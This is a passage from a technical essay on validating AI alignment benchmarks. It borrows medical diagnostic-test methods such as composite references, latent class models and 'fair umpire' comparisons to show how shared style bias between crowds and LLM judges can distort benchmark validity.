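The tests are the most likely to err differently from the crowd. Good formatting can't make a wrong answer match the answer key, although a model can lose marks for not putting its answer in the expected format. Developers can also train for the tests, which leave out most open-ended requests. Experts should notice more factual errors than the crowd, but they may also like well-presented answers. If style misleads the crowd and the experts on the same pairs, the two will outvote the tests under a majority rule.

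We can extend the earlier example with loadings to see how this affects the choice of benchmark. Benchmark 1 measures quality better, while benchmark 2 also rewards style. The crowd's loadings are 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on style. Suppose the experts and the tests also have loadings of 0.8 on quality, but the tests have no loading on style. We put the three measures on the same scale and average them.

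| Reference | Correlation with quality | Correlation with benchmark 1 | Correlation with benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd alone | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Composite, experts' style loading 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Composite, experts' style loading 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Tests alone | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Both composites measure quality better than the crowd does. But the composite still favors the wrong benchmark if the experts like style as much as the crowd does, and favors the right one if they mostly ignore style. The tests alone separate the two benchmarks most clearly, even though they measure quality less well than either composite. For choosing between benchmarks, avoiding a shared bias can therefore matter more than the reference's overall accuracy.

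The example assumes a favorable case, in which everything the tests fail to capture is random noise. Real tests may favor models that are good at short factual questions, and a benchmark made of similar questions would share that bias.

These calculations also assume that all three references measure the same quality. In practice, the crowd measures what voters like, experts may come closer to what users would endorse on reflection, and tests with answer keys measure correctness, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose the crowd ranks three models A, B, C, the experts rank them B, C, A, and the tests rank them C, A, B. Two of the three references put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so majority voting produces no ranking. More data would resolve such a cycle if random errors caused it, but not if the references measure different things.

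Medical composites can mix targets too. Dendukuri and colleagues discuss one that diagnoses a child with tuberculosis if a culture, a microscope examination, a chest X-ray or a skin test is positive. But a skin test can be positive in a child who carries the bacteria but isn't ill. The composite therefore partly measures infection rather than disease, and a new test that correctly gives such a child a negative result would appear to have missed a case.

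A composite of references that measure different things defines what counts as a good model, so its weights are value judgments. Equal weights would let a model make up for wrong answers by being more pleasant to read. That may suit someone who wants a bedtime story, but not someone who wants to know whether two drugs are safe together. If the composite is meant to measure only correctness, it should include votes only as evidence of correctness.

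Naaktgeboren and colleagues recommend reporting the new test's results separately for each combination of component results. For a benchmark, the most informative cases would be pairs of models whose order in the crowd's ranking is reversed when they are scored with answer keys. A benchmark that usually matches the crowd's order on those pairs is a poor measure of correctness, even if it agrees closely with the composite overall.

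## Can accuracy be estimated when no reference is trusted?

A composite reference combines tests using a rule that someone has to choose before knowing which test deserves the most weight. A latent class model derives the weights from the data. It treats the truth as unobserved (latent) and estimates every test's error rates from how often the tests agree with one another, so no test has to serve as the reference. But the basic version assumes conditional independence, meaning that the tests err independently of one another given the truth. If a crowd and an LLM judge both favor a certain style, their errors are correlated, and the model can rate the most valid measure as the least valid.

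### Error rates from agreement alone

In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, the judge flagged 340 as dishonest, the crowd flagged 310, and both flagged the same 223. Suppose now that nobody knows the error rates of the judge or the crowd, or how many answers are dishonest. Even if their errors are independent, several combinations of these values fit the counts exactly.

| Explanation | Dishonest answers | Judge's sensitivity and specificity | Crowd's sensitivity and specificity |
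|---|---|---|---|
| The crowd is never wrong | 31% | 72%, 83% | 100%, 100% |
| The judge is never wrong | 34% | 100%, 100% | 66%, 87% |
| Both make mistakes | 30% | 90%, 90% | 80%, 90% |

The last row is the true one, but we can't tell that from the counts. Two tests sort the 1,000 answers into four groups, so only three of the counts can vary freely. But there are five unknowns: the share of dishonest answers (the prevalence) and two error rates for each test.

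A third test can close the gap. Suppose a fact-checking program has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. Three tests produce eight patterns of results, and so seven free counts, while the number of unknowns rises only to seven. If *π* is the prevalence, the probability that all three tests flag an answer is

P(all three flag) = *π* × *Se*₁*Se*₂*Se*₃ + (1 − *π*) × (1 − *Sp*₁)(1 − *Sp*₂)(1 − *Sp*₃).

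With the true values, the formula gives 0.1512 + 0.0007, so all three tests flag about 152 answers, more than 99% of which are dishonest. For each test that clears the answer instead, 1 − *Se* replaces *Se*, and *Sp* replaces 1 − *Sp*. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the tests err independently. The likelihood is the product of the formula's probabilities over all the answers, and the software searches for the seven values that maximize it.

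Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, worked out the solution for three tests as a set of formulas. The first step is to calculate how much more often two tests flag the same answer than they would by chance. The judge flags 34% of answers and the crowd 31%, so if their results were unrelated, both would flag 10.54%. In fact both flag 22.3%, an excess of 0.1176. The excess is 0.1008 for the judge and the program, and 0.0882 for the crowd and the program. The judge's sensitivity is then

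*Se* = *p* + √(*C*(1 − *π*)/*π*), where *C* = 0.1176 × 0.1008 / 0.0882 = 0.1344

and *p* is the share of answers that the judge flags. The prevalence *π* comes from comparing the three-way pattern of results with the pairwise ones. Here it is 0.3, so the sensitivity is 0.34 + 0.56 = 0.90, the correct value. A test therefore looks accurate if it agrees strongly with each of the other two, compared with how strongly those two agree with each other.

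The same counts would also fit if 70% of the answers were dishonest and every test were worse than chance. Researchers can exclude this possibility only by assuming that the tests are better than chance.

Hui and Walter (1980) found a way to estimate accuracy from two tests by applying both to two populations. Suppose the judge and the crowd also label 1,000 answers from a more honest model. The judge flags 180, the crowd flags 170, and both flag 81. If the crowd were never wrong, the judge's sensitivity would be 72% on the first model and 48% on the second. If we assume that error rates don't change between models, these results contradict each other, so the crowd can't be perfect. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists this assumption along with conditional independence. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study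 of sheep and goats, adds that the prevalence must differ between the populations.

| Design | Unknowns | Free counts |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Five tests, one population | 11 | 31 |

Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the version for human raters, now a standard way to combine crowd labels. It starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority verdict, and estimates each rater's error rates as if the guess were right. It then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each label is, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

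### The same model for scores

Benchmarks usually produce scores rather than yes-or-no labels. The equivalent for scores is a one-factor model, in which each measure is a latent variable multiplied by a loading, plus independent noise. If all the variables are standardized, the correlation between two measures is the product of their loadings. With three measures there are three correlations and three loadings, and the first loading is

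*λ*₁ = √(*r*₁₂ × *r*₁₃ / *r*₂₃).

This has the same form as *C* in the formula for sensitivity. If the latent variable is quality, a measure's loading is its validity, meaning its correlation with quality.

Suppose the three measures are a crowd ranking, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge, and an accuracy test with an answer key. As in the earlier example with two benchmarks, quality and style are unrelated. The crowd ranking loads 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on style, the benchmark loads 0.7 and 0.6, and the accuracy test loads 0.9 and 0. The crowd ranking and the benchmark then correlate at 0.86, the crowd ranking and the accuracy test at 0.72, and the benchmark and the accuracy test at 0.63.

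| Measure | True validity | Validity estimated by the one-factor model |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd ranking | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Judge-scored benchmark | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy test | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The latent variable model ranks the accuracy test last, although it is the most valid measure. The model allows only one shared cause, so agreement on style between the crowd and the benchmark counts as evidence that both are accurate. As a result, the latent variable partly measures style. If we use the model to score language models, the crowd ranking gets 92% of the weight and the accuracy test gets 2%. The resulting scores correlate at 0.81 with quality and 0.50 with style, almost exactly as the crowd ranking does alone.

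Nothing in the results reveals the problem, because three loadings can reproduce three correlations perfectly. If the bias were slightly stronger, with the benchmark's loading on style at 0.65 instead of 0.6, the crowd's estimated validity would be just above 1, an impossible value that would have shown that something was wrong.

With a fourth measure, we can check the model. Suppose we add a second accuracy test with a loading of 0.8 on quality and none on style. The four measures have six correlations, and no single latent variable can reproduce them all. The fit becomes perfect if we let one pair of measures share something besides that variable, and this works for either of two pairs.

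| Measure | Validity if the crowd and the benchmark share a bias | Validity if the two tests share a bias |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd ranking | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Judge-scored benchmark | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| First accuracy test | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Second accuracy test | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The first explanation is true by construction. The second is also reasonable, since scores on two tests might both depend on skill at short factual questions. Both explanations match all six correlations exactly, so a larger sample could not help us distinguish between them.

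The correlations that Feuer and colleagues published for eight leading models have this pattern. Arena and Arena-Hard correlated well with each other, as did the conventional tests HELM and LiveBench, but the correlations between the two groups were weaker. For Arena, HELM and LiveBench, the formula gives a validity of 0.69 for Arena and 0.95 for LiveBench. If Arena-Hard replaces HELM, LiveBench's validity falls to 0.64 and Arena's rises to an impossible 1.02. Eight models are too few for precise estimates, but we would expect a change this large if each pair shares something that the other pair lacks.

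### What happened in medicine

Pepe and Janes tested the latent class model on 666 results from three hearing tests for which the true diagnosis was known. They fitted the model without the diagnoses and then compared its estimates with the truth.

| | Latent class estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| People with impaired hearing | 54% | 42% |
| First test, sensitivity and specificity | 84%, 87% | 66%, 60% |
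| Second test, sensitivity and specificity | 76%, 87% | 62%, 64% |
| Third test, sensitivity and specificity | 90%, 69% | 75%, 46% |

The tests tended to make the same mistakes, and the model counted this agreement as accuracy. It estimated a 99% chance of impaired hearing for people with three positive results, but only 63% of them had it. The estimates still reproduce the test results exactly, and with three tests there is no way to check for shared errors without the diagnoses. Pepe and Janes caution strongly against using the method in that situation.

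They also object that researchers who cannot define a disease don't know what the estimated accuracy refers to. The latent class is whatever best explains the agreement among the tests. The published version of their paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2006), concludes that researchers need to have a clear clinical definition of the disease and understand the biology of how the tests produce their results.

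Adding more tests often fails to reveal which of them share errors, as Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*. If a model assumes the wrong kind of dependence between tests, its estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence can be biased, and with few tests the usual measures of fit may not distinguish it from the right model. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for diagnosing a parasitic worm infection, it is typically very difficult to tell different forms of dependence apart with ten tests or fewer.

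In a French study, *Different latent class models were used and evaluated*, Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018) analyzed stool samples from 623 patients, using five tests for campylobacter, a common cause of bacterial gut infections. The usual reference is culture, but the bacteria are fragile and sometimes fail to grow. Three of the other tests detect campylobacter proteins, so they may make the same mistakes as each other. The researchers compared three models. The table shows how many patients each model predicted would test positive on all five tests (the actual number was 41) and the model's improvement on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters.

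| Assumption | Patients predicted to have five positive results | Improvement in the criterion | Overall tests of fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five tests err independently | 34.2 | – | Rejected |
| All five tests share errors | 42.4 | 17.6 | Rejected |
| Only the three protein tests share errors | 40.2 | 29.6 | Narrowly passed |

Under the third model, culture detects 82% of infections, with a 95% interval from 70% to 90%. The two best protein tests have sensitivities of 97% and 98.5% and specificities of 98% and 99%. All four protein-test figures are higher than the researchers' estimates when they treated culture as perfect. In a 2016 abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* about the same work, Asselineau, Perez and colleagues warned that different assumptions about dependence can lead to inconsistent estimates of accuracy.

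Asselineau and colleagues separated the models more successfully than Albert and Dodd's work might suggest, but their evidence is limited. All five tests agreed on 563 of the 623 patients, so the choice between models depended largely on the other 60. Even the preferred model left unexplained dependence between two pairs of tests. The estimates changed little when the researchers removed any one of the three protein tests, but each of these analyses still included the other two.

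The choice mattered more in a study of 320 patients in Thailand who may have had melioidosis, a serious bacterial infection. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* describes the study. The original researchers had one culture test and four blood tests, and tried several patterns of dependence among the blood tests. They reported in *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* that allowing for dependence moderately changed every estimate. In their final model, culture detected only 60% of infections.

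Benchmark designers are in a weaker position than these researchers. They can collect thousands of judgments of individual answers, but a comparison of rankings may include only 20 models. What they want to measure is also less clearly defined. Asselineau and colleagues defend latent class models for infections because a bacterium is either present or absent, and the tests detect it directly. Whether an answer contains an invented reference is similarly clear, but whether it is good is not, and a latent class found by comparing votes with judges' scores need not match anyone's definition of a good answer.

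### Using knowledge from outside the data

The two explanations for the four-measure example fit equally well but may not be equally believable. Headings and bold text sway both voters and LLM judges but don't affect grading against an answer key, which is a reason to allow for errors shared by the crowd and the benchmark. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends that researchers ideally decide beforehand which tests depend on each other, based on how the tests work. The study of sheep and goats did this by allowing for dependence between two antibody tests because both measure the same biological process.

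Researchers can also include such knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution they choose for an error rate before seeing the data. In the melioidosis study, for example, they assumed that culture never gives a false positive. Three tests provide seven independent counts, which can determine at most seven unknowns, so estimating an eighth requires a prior. If the data cannot determine a value, though, the estimate will largely reflect the prior.

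Lorenz, Razafindrakoto and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Schistosoma infections in endemic countries*, used three tests for parasitic worms on 1,339 adults in Madagascar. They tried several patterns of dependence between the tests, since a light infection might escape all three. To avoid the mirror-image solution, they restricted some error rates to values above 40%. Earlier studies had put one test's specificity above 95%, but the new estimates were 66% in one region and 70% in the others. The test may have performed worse in Madagascar, or the latent class may differ from what earlier studies counted as an infection. Lorenz and colleagues also ran versions of the model with informative priors for specificity. Comparing such versions shows how much the conclusions depend on the assumptions, but not which assumptions are right.

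When tests measure different things, a model can have more than two classes. *Determination of the performance of a novel diagnostic test* deals with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that can live in the gut without causing illness. Some tests detect the bacterium, others the gene for its toxin, and others the toxin itself. The researchers used four classes, from no bacteria to toxin present, and specified which class each kind of test should detect. In *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, Menten and Lesaffre (2015) point out that the ordinary model requires all the tests to reflect the same disease state. A model of benchmarks could similarly have one latent variable for correctness and another for what voters enjoy.

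Style can also be a separate latent variable. In the three-measure example, if we could measure style perfectly and remove it first, the formula would give the correct validities of 0.80 for the crowd, 0.70 for the benchmark and 0.90 for the accuracy test. But style control leaves out tone. If formatting accounts for 64% of the variance in style and tone for the rest, as in the earlier example, removing formatting alone gives 0.87, 0.76 and 0.82. This brings the estimates closer to the correct values, but the crowd still appears more valid than the accuracy test.

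### More populations or some verified cases

Running two tests in three populations isn't enough to estimate the tests' shared errors. It produces nine free counts, and there are nine unknowns if we include one term for shared errors on honest answers and another for shared errors on dishonest ones. But the nine equations don't have a unique solution.

Two tests would produce one table of results on honest answers only and another on dishonest answers only. A population with 30% dishonest answers has a table 30% of the way from the first to the second, and every other population's table lies on the same straight line. If the tests' errors are independent, we can locate the ends of the line, because those are the points where the two tests' results are unrelated. Without that assumption, we can't locate the ends, however many populations we add.

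The populations may also differ in more than prevalence. If one model's dishonest answers are obvious and another's are polished, the crowd's error rates won't be the same for both.

True labels for some cases provide information that more populations cannot. In a follow-up study described by the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd combined a latent class model with a perfect reference for a fraction of the cases. Verifying even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence between the tests. In the hearing data, for example, checking 20 people who each had three positive results would have found about 13 with impaired hearing, whereas the model predicted all 20.

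The sample has to include cases on which the tests agree, as the problems with discrepant analysis showed. The sample also needs a nearly error-free reference, which experts who share the crowd's taste for style could not provide.

### Asking one judge many times

Some developers have an LLM judge rate each answer several times and then combine the ratings. If the errors were independent, the repeated ratings could serve as separate tests. Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested this in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, using 52,500 judgments. Seven open-weight models each judged whether 250 answers matched known solutions, repeating every judgment ten times under each of three prompts.

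The ratings were far from independent. On the balanced half of the study, in which about half the answers were correct, the correlation between two ratings of the same answer was between 0.50 and 0.93. The number of independent ratings that *N* correlated ones are worth is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation. For Qwen3-8B, with a correlation of 0.71, ten ratings were worth 1.35 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.41.

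The ordinary latent class model fails badly on such data because it assumes that a judge's errors are independent from one rating to the next. Under that assumption, a judge that accepts 15% of wrong answers would accept a wrong answer ten times in a row only about six times in a billion, so the model treats ten acceptances as near-certain proof that an answer is correct. But if the judge makes the same mistake every time, it will accept 15% of wrong answers all ten times.

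Zhang and Martinez replaced it with a beta-binomial model, in which each answer has its own probability of acceptance. These probabilities vary around one average for correct answers and another for wrong ones, and one extra parameter, *ρ*, controls how much they vary. The model generally needs at least five ratings per answer, compared with three for the ordinary version. Zhang and Martinez fitted both models in 42 settings (seven judges, three prompts and two sets of answers) and checked the results against human labels.

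| | Ordinary model | Beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 95% intervals that contained the true rate of wrongly accepted answers, balanced set | 0% | 90% |
| The same, harder set | 0% | 57% |
| Average width of those intervals, balanced set | 4 percentage points | 53 percentage points |
| Settings in which the model underestimated total error | 42 of 42 | 26 of 42 |

The new model's intervals reflect its uncertainty better, but an interval 53 points wide is of little use for assessing a judge. In simulations where the false acceptance and false rejection rates added up to 25%, with ten ratings per answer and a correlation of 0.75, the ordinary model estimated the total at about 8% and the beta-binomial model at about 15%. At a correlation of 0.90, the estimates were about 3% and 6%. These simulations used a simpler fitting method than the main study, so the results are not directly comparable.

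The model also assumes that the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. On the harder set, none of the seven judges did so when the prompt left out the known solution. The model then ranked the answers worse than chance, because it used the judges' preferences as evidence of correctness. LLM judges on open-ended benchmarks never have a known solution, so this is the most worrying result for benchmark designers.

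In those seven settings, human labels for a tenth of the answers reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 27 percentage points to 4. The benefit would probably be smaller with a random sample, because the researchers chose the labeled answers to match the true proportions of correct and wrong ones. The labels did little to improve the model's classification of individual unlabeled answers as correct or wrong.

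### Separating quality from shared bias

Different judges can also share biases. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) represents these biases with their own latent variables, called confounders. The judges were 11 to 20 language models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

CARE separates the correlations between the judges' scores into a part due to direct links between a few pairs of judges and a part due to factors that influence many judges at once. The spectral version, CARE-SVD, treats the strongest shared factor as quality and weights the judges by their loadings on it. CARE-Tensor sorts the judges into three groups that appear to err independently and uses them much like three diagnostic tests. Its basic form has four classes, one for each combination of good or bad quality with the confounder present or absent.

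The table shows how often each method matched the labels in six datasets of yes-or-no judgments and preferences.

| Dataset | Simple average | Dawid and Skene's model | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
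| SHP | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

Dawid and Skene's model, which assumes independent errors, did worse than a simple average on four of the six datasets, and much worse on two. CARE-Tensor beat the average on all six. CARE-SVD was best on two but did worse than the average on three, and someone without labels would not know which version to trust on new data. On six other datasets with numerical ratings, CARE-SVD had the smallest error every time. The paper's headline figure, a 26.8% reduction in error, is for CARE-SVD relative to majority voting on one of these datasets, where the reduction relative to a simple average was 9%.

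The Arena results are a limited test of whether a method removes style bias, because the labels are the crowd's votes and a method that removed style completely might match them less well. A more informative experiment used answers to which other researchers had added either emoji and formatting or a fake citation, without changing the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 10, the emoji and formatting changed the average of the judges' scores by 0.51 points and CARE-SVD's combined score by 0.38. The fake citation changed them by 0.33 and 0.23. CARE therefore removed only about a quarter of the influence of style.

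The weakest step is deciding which factor is quality. Zhao and colleagues assume that quality causes the strongest agreement among judges, while biases are weaker or affect fewer of them. Their proof for the spectral version also requires the judges' links to quality to be orthogonal to their links to each confounder. If every judge rewards quality, each confounder must then raise some judges' scores and lower others'. A preference for long answers shared by all the judges violates this condition, though the method can tolerate small departures from it.

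In the extreme case, suppose 20 judges all load 0.6 on quality and 0.6 on style. Their scores contain a single shared factor, an equal mixture of the two, which correlates with quality at 0.71. No analysis of these scores alone could separate quality from style, however many similar judges we added. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to identify the quality factor when the usual assumption is doubtful. This can help only if the judges differ enough for the method to find separate factors, and if the human raters aren't swayed by style themselves.

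## How should an alignment benchmark be validated?

Scores alone can't distinguish quality from a shared bias, so validation also needs evidence that doesn't come from the scores. The procedure below starts with the steps that take the least work.

| Step | Reason | Approximate cost | Established in medicine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the target and whose judgment counts | A score can be valid for one target and not for another | A few hours | Yes |
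| List the reference's likely errors and mark those the benchmark may share | Shared errors raise agreement | A day or two of reading votes | Yes, when choosing which tests may err together |
| Report agreement next to a trivial baseline | Something irrelevant may agree almost as well | Almost nothing | No |
| Change an answer's style and keep its content | Measures style bias directly | $20 for 500 pairs with an LLM judge, or about 2,900 votes | No |
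| Have blinded experts check random agreements and disagreements | Estimates accuracy and shared errors | 80 expert hours for 400 comparisons | Yes |
| Recalculate accuracy under several levels of shared error | Shows whether the conclusion rests on an assumption | An afternoon | Yes, with latent class models |
| Judge disagreements by a third criterion, such as outcomes | Can justify replacing the reference | Weeks or months | Yes |

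The judge's cost is based on Li and colleagues' figure of $20 for 1,000 judgments, enough to compare 500 pairs in both orders. The expert hours are based on an assumed four minutes per comparison for each of three people. Applying the medical steps to language models is a proposal, and there is no record yet of how often the full procedure would change a benchmark's conclusion.

### The target and the people who judge it

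Designers who write that a benchmark "agrees with humans" should say which humans. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared an LLM judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the average rating of three experts, but at only 0.04 with that of five crowdworkers. Larger judge models agreed more closely with the experts, but no more closely with the crowdworkers.

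The reliability of the crowdworkers' average rating for coherence was 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the experts, so both groups would have passed a consistency check. But which system wrote a summary explained about 27% of the variation in the experts' ratings and only 1% in the crowdworkers', no more than expected by chance, so the crowdworkers' ratings couldn't be used to rank the systems. Part of this gap may come from the procedure, because the experts saw one another's scores before a second round of rating and the crowdworkers did not.

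After choosing a reference, designers can identify which of its likely errors the benchmark might share. If the reference is human votes, for example, an LLM judge might share the voters' preference for bold text, but not a preference for faster models, because the judge isn't given response times.

### A baseline for agreement

A correlation of 0.8 with the crowd is less impressive when answer length alone reaches 0.78, as it did in the RSI Arena study. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics tests to explain the logic. If two such tests correlate no better with each other than with a geography quiz, there is little reason to think they measure mathematical ability in particular.

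LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* includes such a baseline, a rule based only on length. On hard prompts, the rule matched 59.8% of Arena votes, while the best combination of LLM judges matched 68.6%. If chance is 50%, the rule's advantage over chance was about half that of the judges. But the rule did not help identify correct answers, choosing them only 46% of the time on questions with known answers.

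The result also depends on whether researchers compare single votes or whole rankings. When LMArena used the length rule to rank 20 models, the resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of only 0.34 with the crowd ranking, compared with 0.97 for the judges. Designers should report the baseline for both single votes and whole rankings.

### Checking individual answers

Designers should run the rewriting experiments described earlier on both the judge and the crowd, to find out which biases the two share.

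Experts can then estimate how often the benchmark is right, if they don't know what the judge or the crowd chose. Their sample has to include cases where the judge and the crowd agree, because checking only disagreements makes the benchmark look better than it is. A panel of LLM judges can't replace the experts. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) found that the majority verdict of 17 judges differed from the human choice in 34% of Arena comparisons. Even in the half of the comparisons that their method rated most trustworthy, the two differed 19.5% of the time.

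### How many models are enough?

Suppose a benchmark correlates at 0.9 with the crowd ranking. To find a 95% confidence interval, we first transform the correlation *r* to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)) = ½ ln(1.9/0.1) = 1.472.

With *n* models, the standard error of *z* is 1/√(*n* − 3). We add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, then reverse the transformation.

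| Models | Standard error of *z* | Interval for *z* | Interval for the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.378 | 0.731 to 2.213 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 23 | 0.224 | 1.034 to 1.910 | 0.78 to 0.96 |

It would take about 85 models to raise the lower end of the interval to 0.85. These intervals are for Pearson's correlation, and Spearman's are somewhat wider. Both assume that the models are independent draws from a larger population, but ten models from three companies contain less information than ten independent draws would.

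Measured agreement between benchmarks depends on which models are compared as well as how many. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of benchmarks and found that the Kendall correlation between Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on the number of models. With only a few models, the standard deviation of the correlation across random selections approached 0.25. Benchmarks also agreed less on models with neighboring ranks than on models of widely different ability.

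They recommend using at least ten models, choosing them at random, and reporting agreement separately for closely matched models. A developer choosing between two good models needs this last figure. They also recommend combining several benchmarks into one reference, which helps only if those benchmarks don't share a bias. Together, these recommendations reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

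They also propose that a benchmark passes if its correlation with the reference is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks. This could do harm, because an unbiased benchmark may fail if most of the others share the crowd's taste for style. For example, if the others have an average correlation of 0.86 with the crowd and a standard deviation of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.76, and a better measure of quality with a correlation of 0.72 would be rejected.

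Newer results show lower agreement. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ranked 22 recent models on Arena-Hard v2.0 with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using each model in turn as the baseline. The rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.48 with Arena's, which means they ordered about 74% of model pairs the same way, compared with about 90% for the original Arena-Hard at launch. Both the models and the prompts had changed since then, so the study doesn't establish which caused the drop.

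The correlation ranged from 0.32 with o3 as the baseline to 0.58 with Qwen3 32B. The strongest model makes a poor baseline because it beats nearly every other model. o3 defeated all the others on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts revealed little about how the others compared. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a benchmark would need 1,372 prompts to reliably detect that one model beats another 55% to 45% with o3 as the baseline, and about 1,000 even with the most informative baseline.

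Rewriting tests and expert checks avoid the shortage of models because they count answers, and designers can always collect more of those.

### How a new test can replace its reference

When a benchmark is validated against a crowd ranking, it scores lower for correcting the crowd's mistakes. BMJ's *Tarnished gold* (2012) describes the same problem in medicine, where an infection that PCR detects but culture misses is counted as a false positive if culture is the reference test.

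Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, propose a way to compare a new test with a biased reference. Researchers look at the cases where the two tests disagree and use a third criterion as a "fair umpire". This criterion can be wrong sometimes, but it must not favor either test. It could be the patient's later health, response to treatment, exposure to a known cause of the disease, or another test. For example, if patients with a positive PCR and a negative culture usually recover on antibiotics and get worse without them, PCR was probably right.

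An imperfect umpire is enough because its mistakes affect both sides equally. Suppose a benchmark and a crowd disagree about 1,000 pairs of answers, and the benchmark is right about 550. An umpire that is right 70% of the time, whoever is right, would side with the benchmark on

0.7 × 550 + 0.3 × 450 = 520 pairs.

The benchmark's lead shrinks but doesn't reverse. Suppose instead that the umpire shares the crowd's taste, so it is right on 90% of the pairs where the crowd is right but only 50% of those where the benchmark is right. It would side with the benchmark on 0.5 × 550 + 0.1 × 450 = 320 pairs, and the crowd would wrongly appear more accurate.

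A less accurate umpire requires a larger study. If the benchmark is right in 55% of disagreements, the study needs about 780 disagreements to have an 80% chance of detecting this with a perfect umpire, and about 4,900 with the umpire that is right 70% of the time.

### What could be the umpire for language models?

An alignment benchmark is best validated against results that a reader's impression of the answer can't easily change. For example, a program can be run on tests written afterwards, and pupils who each used one of two explanations can take an exam a week later. A company could count how many customers had to ask again about the same problem, though a polished wrong answer might delay the second call. A satisfaction survey would be a poor choice because it would bring back the preference for style.

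Researchers can deliberately make a model worse, for example by training it on false facts, as the counterpart of exposure to a known cause. If the crowd still prefers that model but the benchmark doesn't rank it higher, the benchmark is probably the better measure of correctness.

Forecasts are easier to validate because they can eventually be checked against what happened. In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) had models predict the effects of changes at simulated bank call centers, such as new staff schedules or an AI voice agent. They ranked 12 models on these forecasts and compared that ranking with one based on the models' forecasts for 33 real changes in organizations. They disguised the real cases and excluded those whose outcome a model seemed to know. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.92, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.92 from resampling the real changes.

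The benchmark ordered 89% of model pairs the same way the real changes did, compared with 67% for a ranking by price and 60% for Arena's leaderboard. Arena isn't designed to measure forecasting, so its lower figure isn't a failure, but it shows why a general ranking can't replace a measure of a specific target.

Siddiqui and Perera fixed their main success criteria before running the benchmark but finalized the set of real changes afterwards. The result depends heavily on two changes at one US bank. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.73. Forecasters who judge their own uncertainty well also score better in both rankings, and that skill carried over from the simulations to the real cases. This may have raised the agreement between the rankings, much as style does on Arena, though judging uncertainty is arguably part of forecasting well.

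An easier test is whether a ranking holds on tasks that developers haven't seen. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging agent benchmarks this way. It cites a competition in which the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 for 20 teams on planning and −0.13 for 13 teams on execution. The interval for the execution correlation runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so the ranking's failure to hold there could be partly chance. New tasks also don't remove a bias if the same judge scores them.

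### Preference Proxy Evaluations: real results, but the same voters

LMArena's 2024 project, Preference Proxy Evaluations, came close to using outcomes as the standard. It tested reward models, which are trained to predict people's preferences and then used to train other models. A good reward model should produce a good model, so the researchers trained models with them and looked at how those models turned out.

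The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models chose among these answers, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's choices. Arena visitors then cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained copies and three unaltered models. The table shows five of the nine. The first two columns of results cover hard Arena prompts, before any training.

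| Reward model | Votes it matched | Spearman correlation with the crowd's ranking of 20 models | Arena score of the model it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
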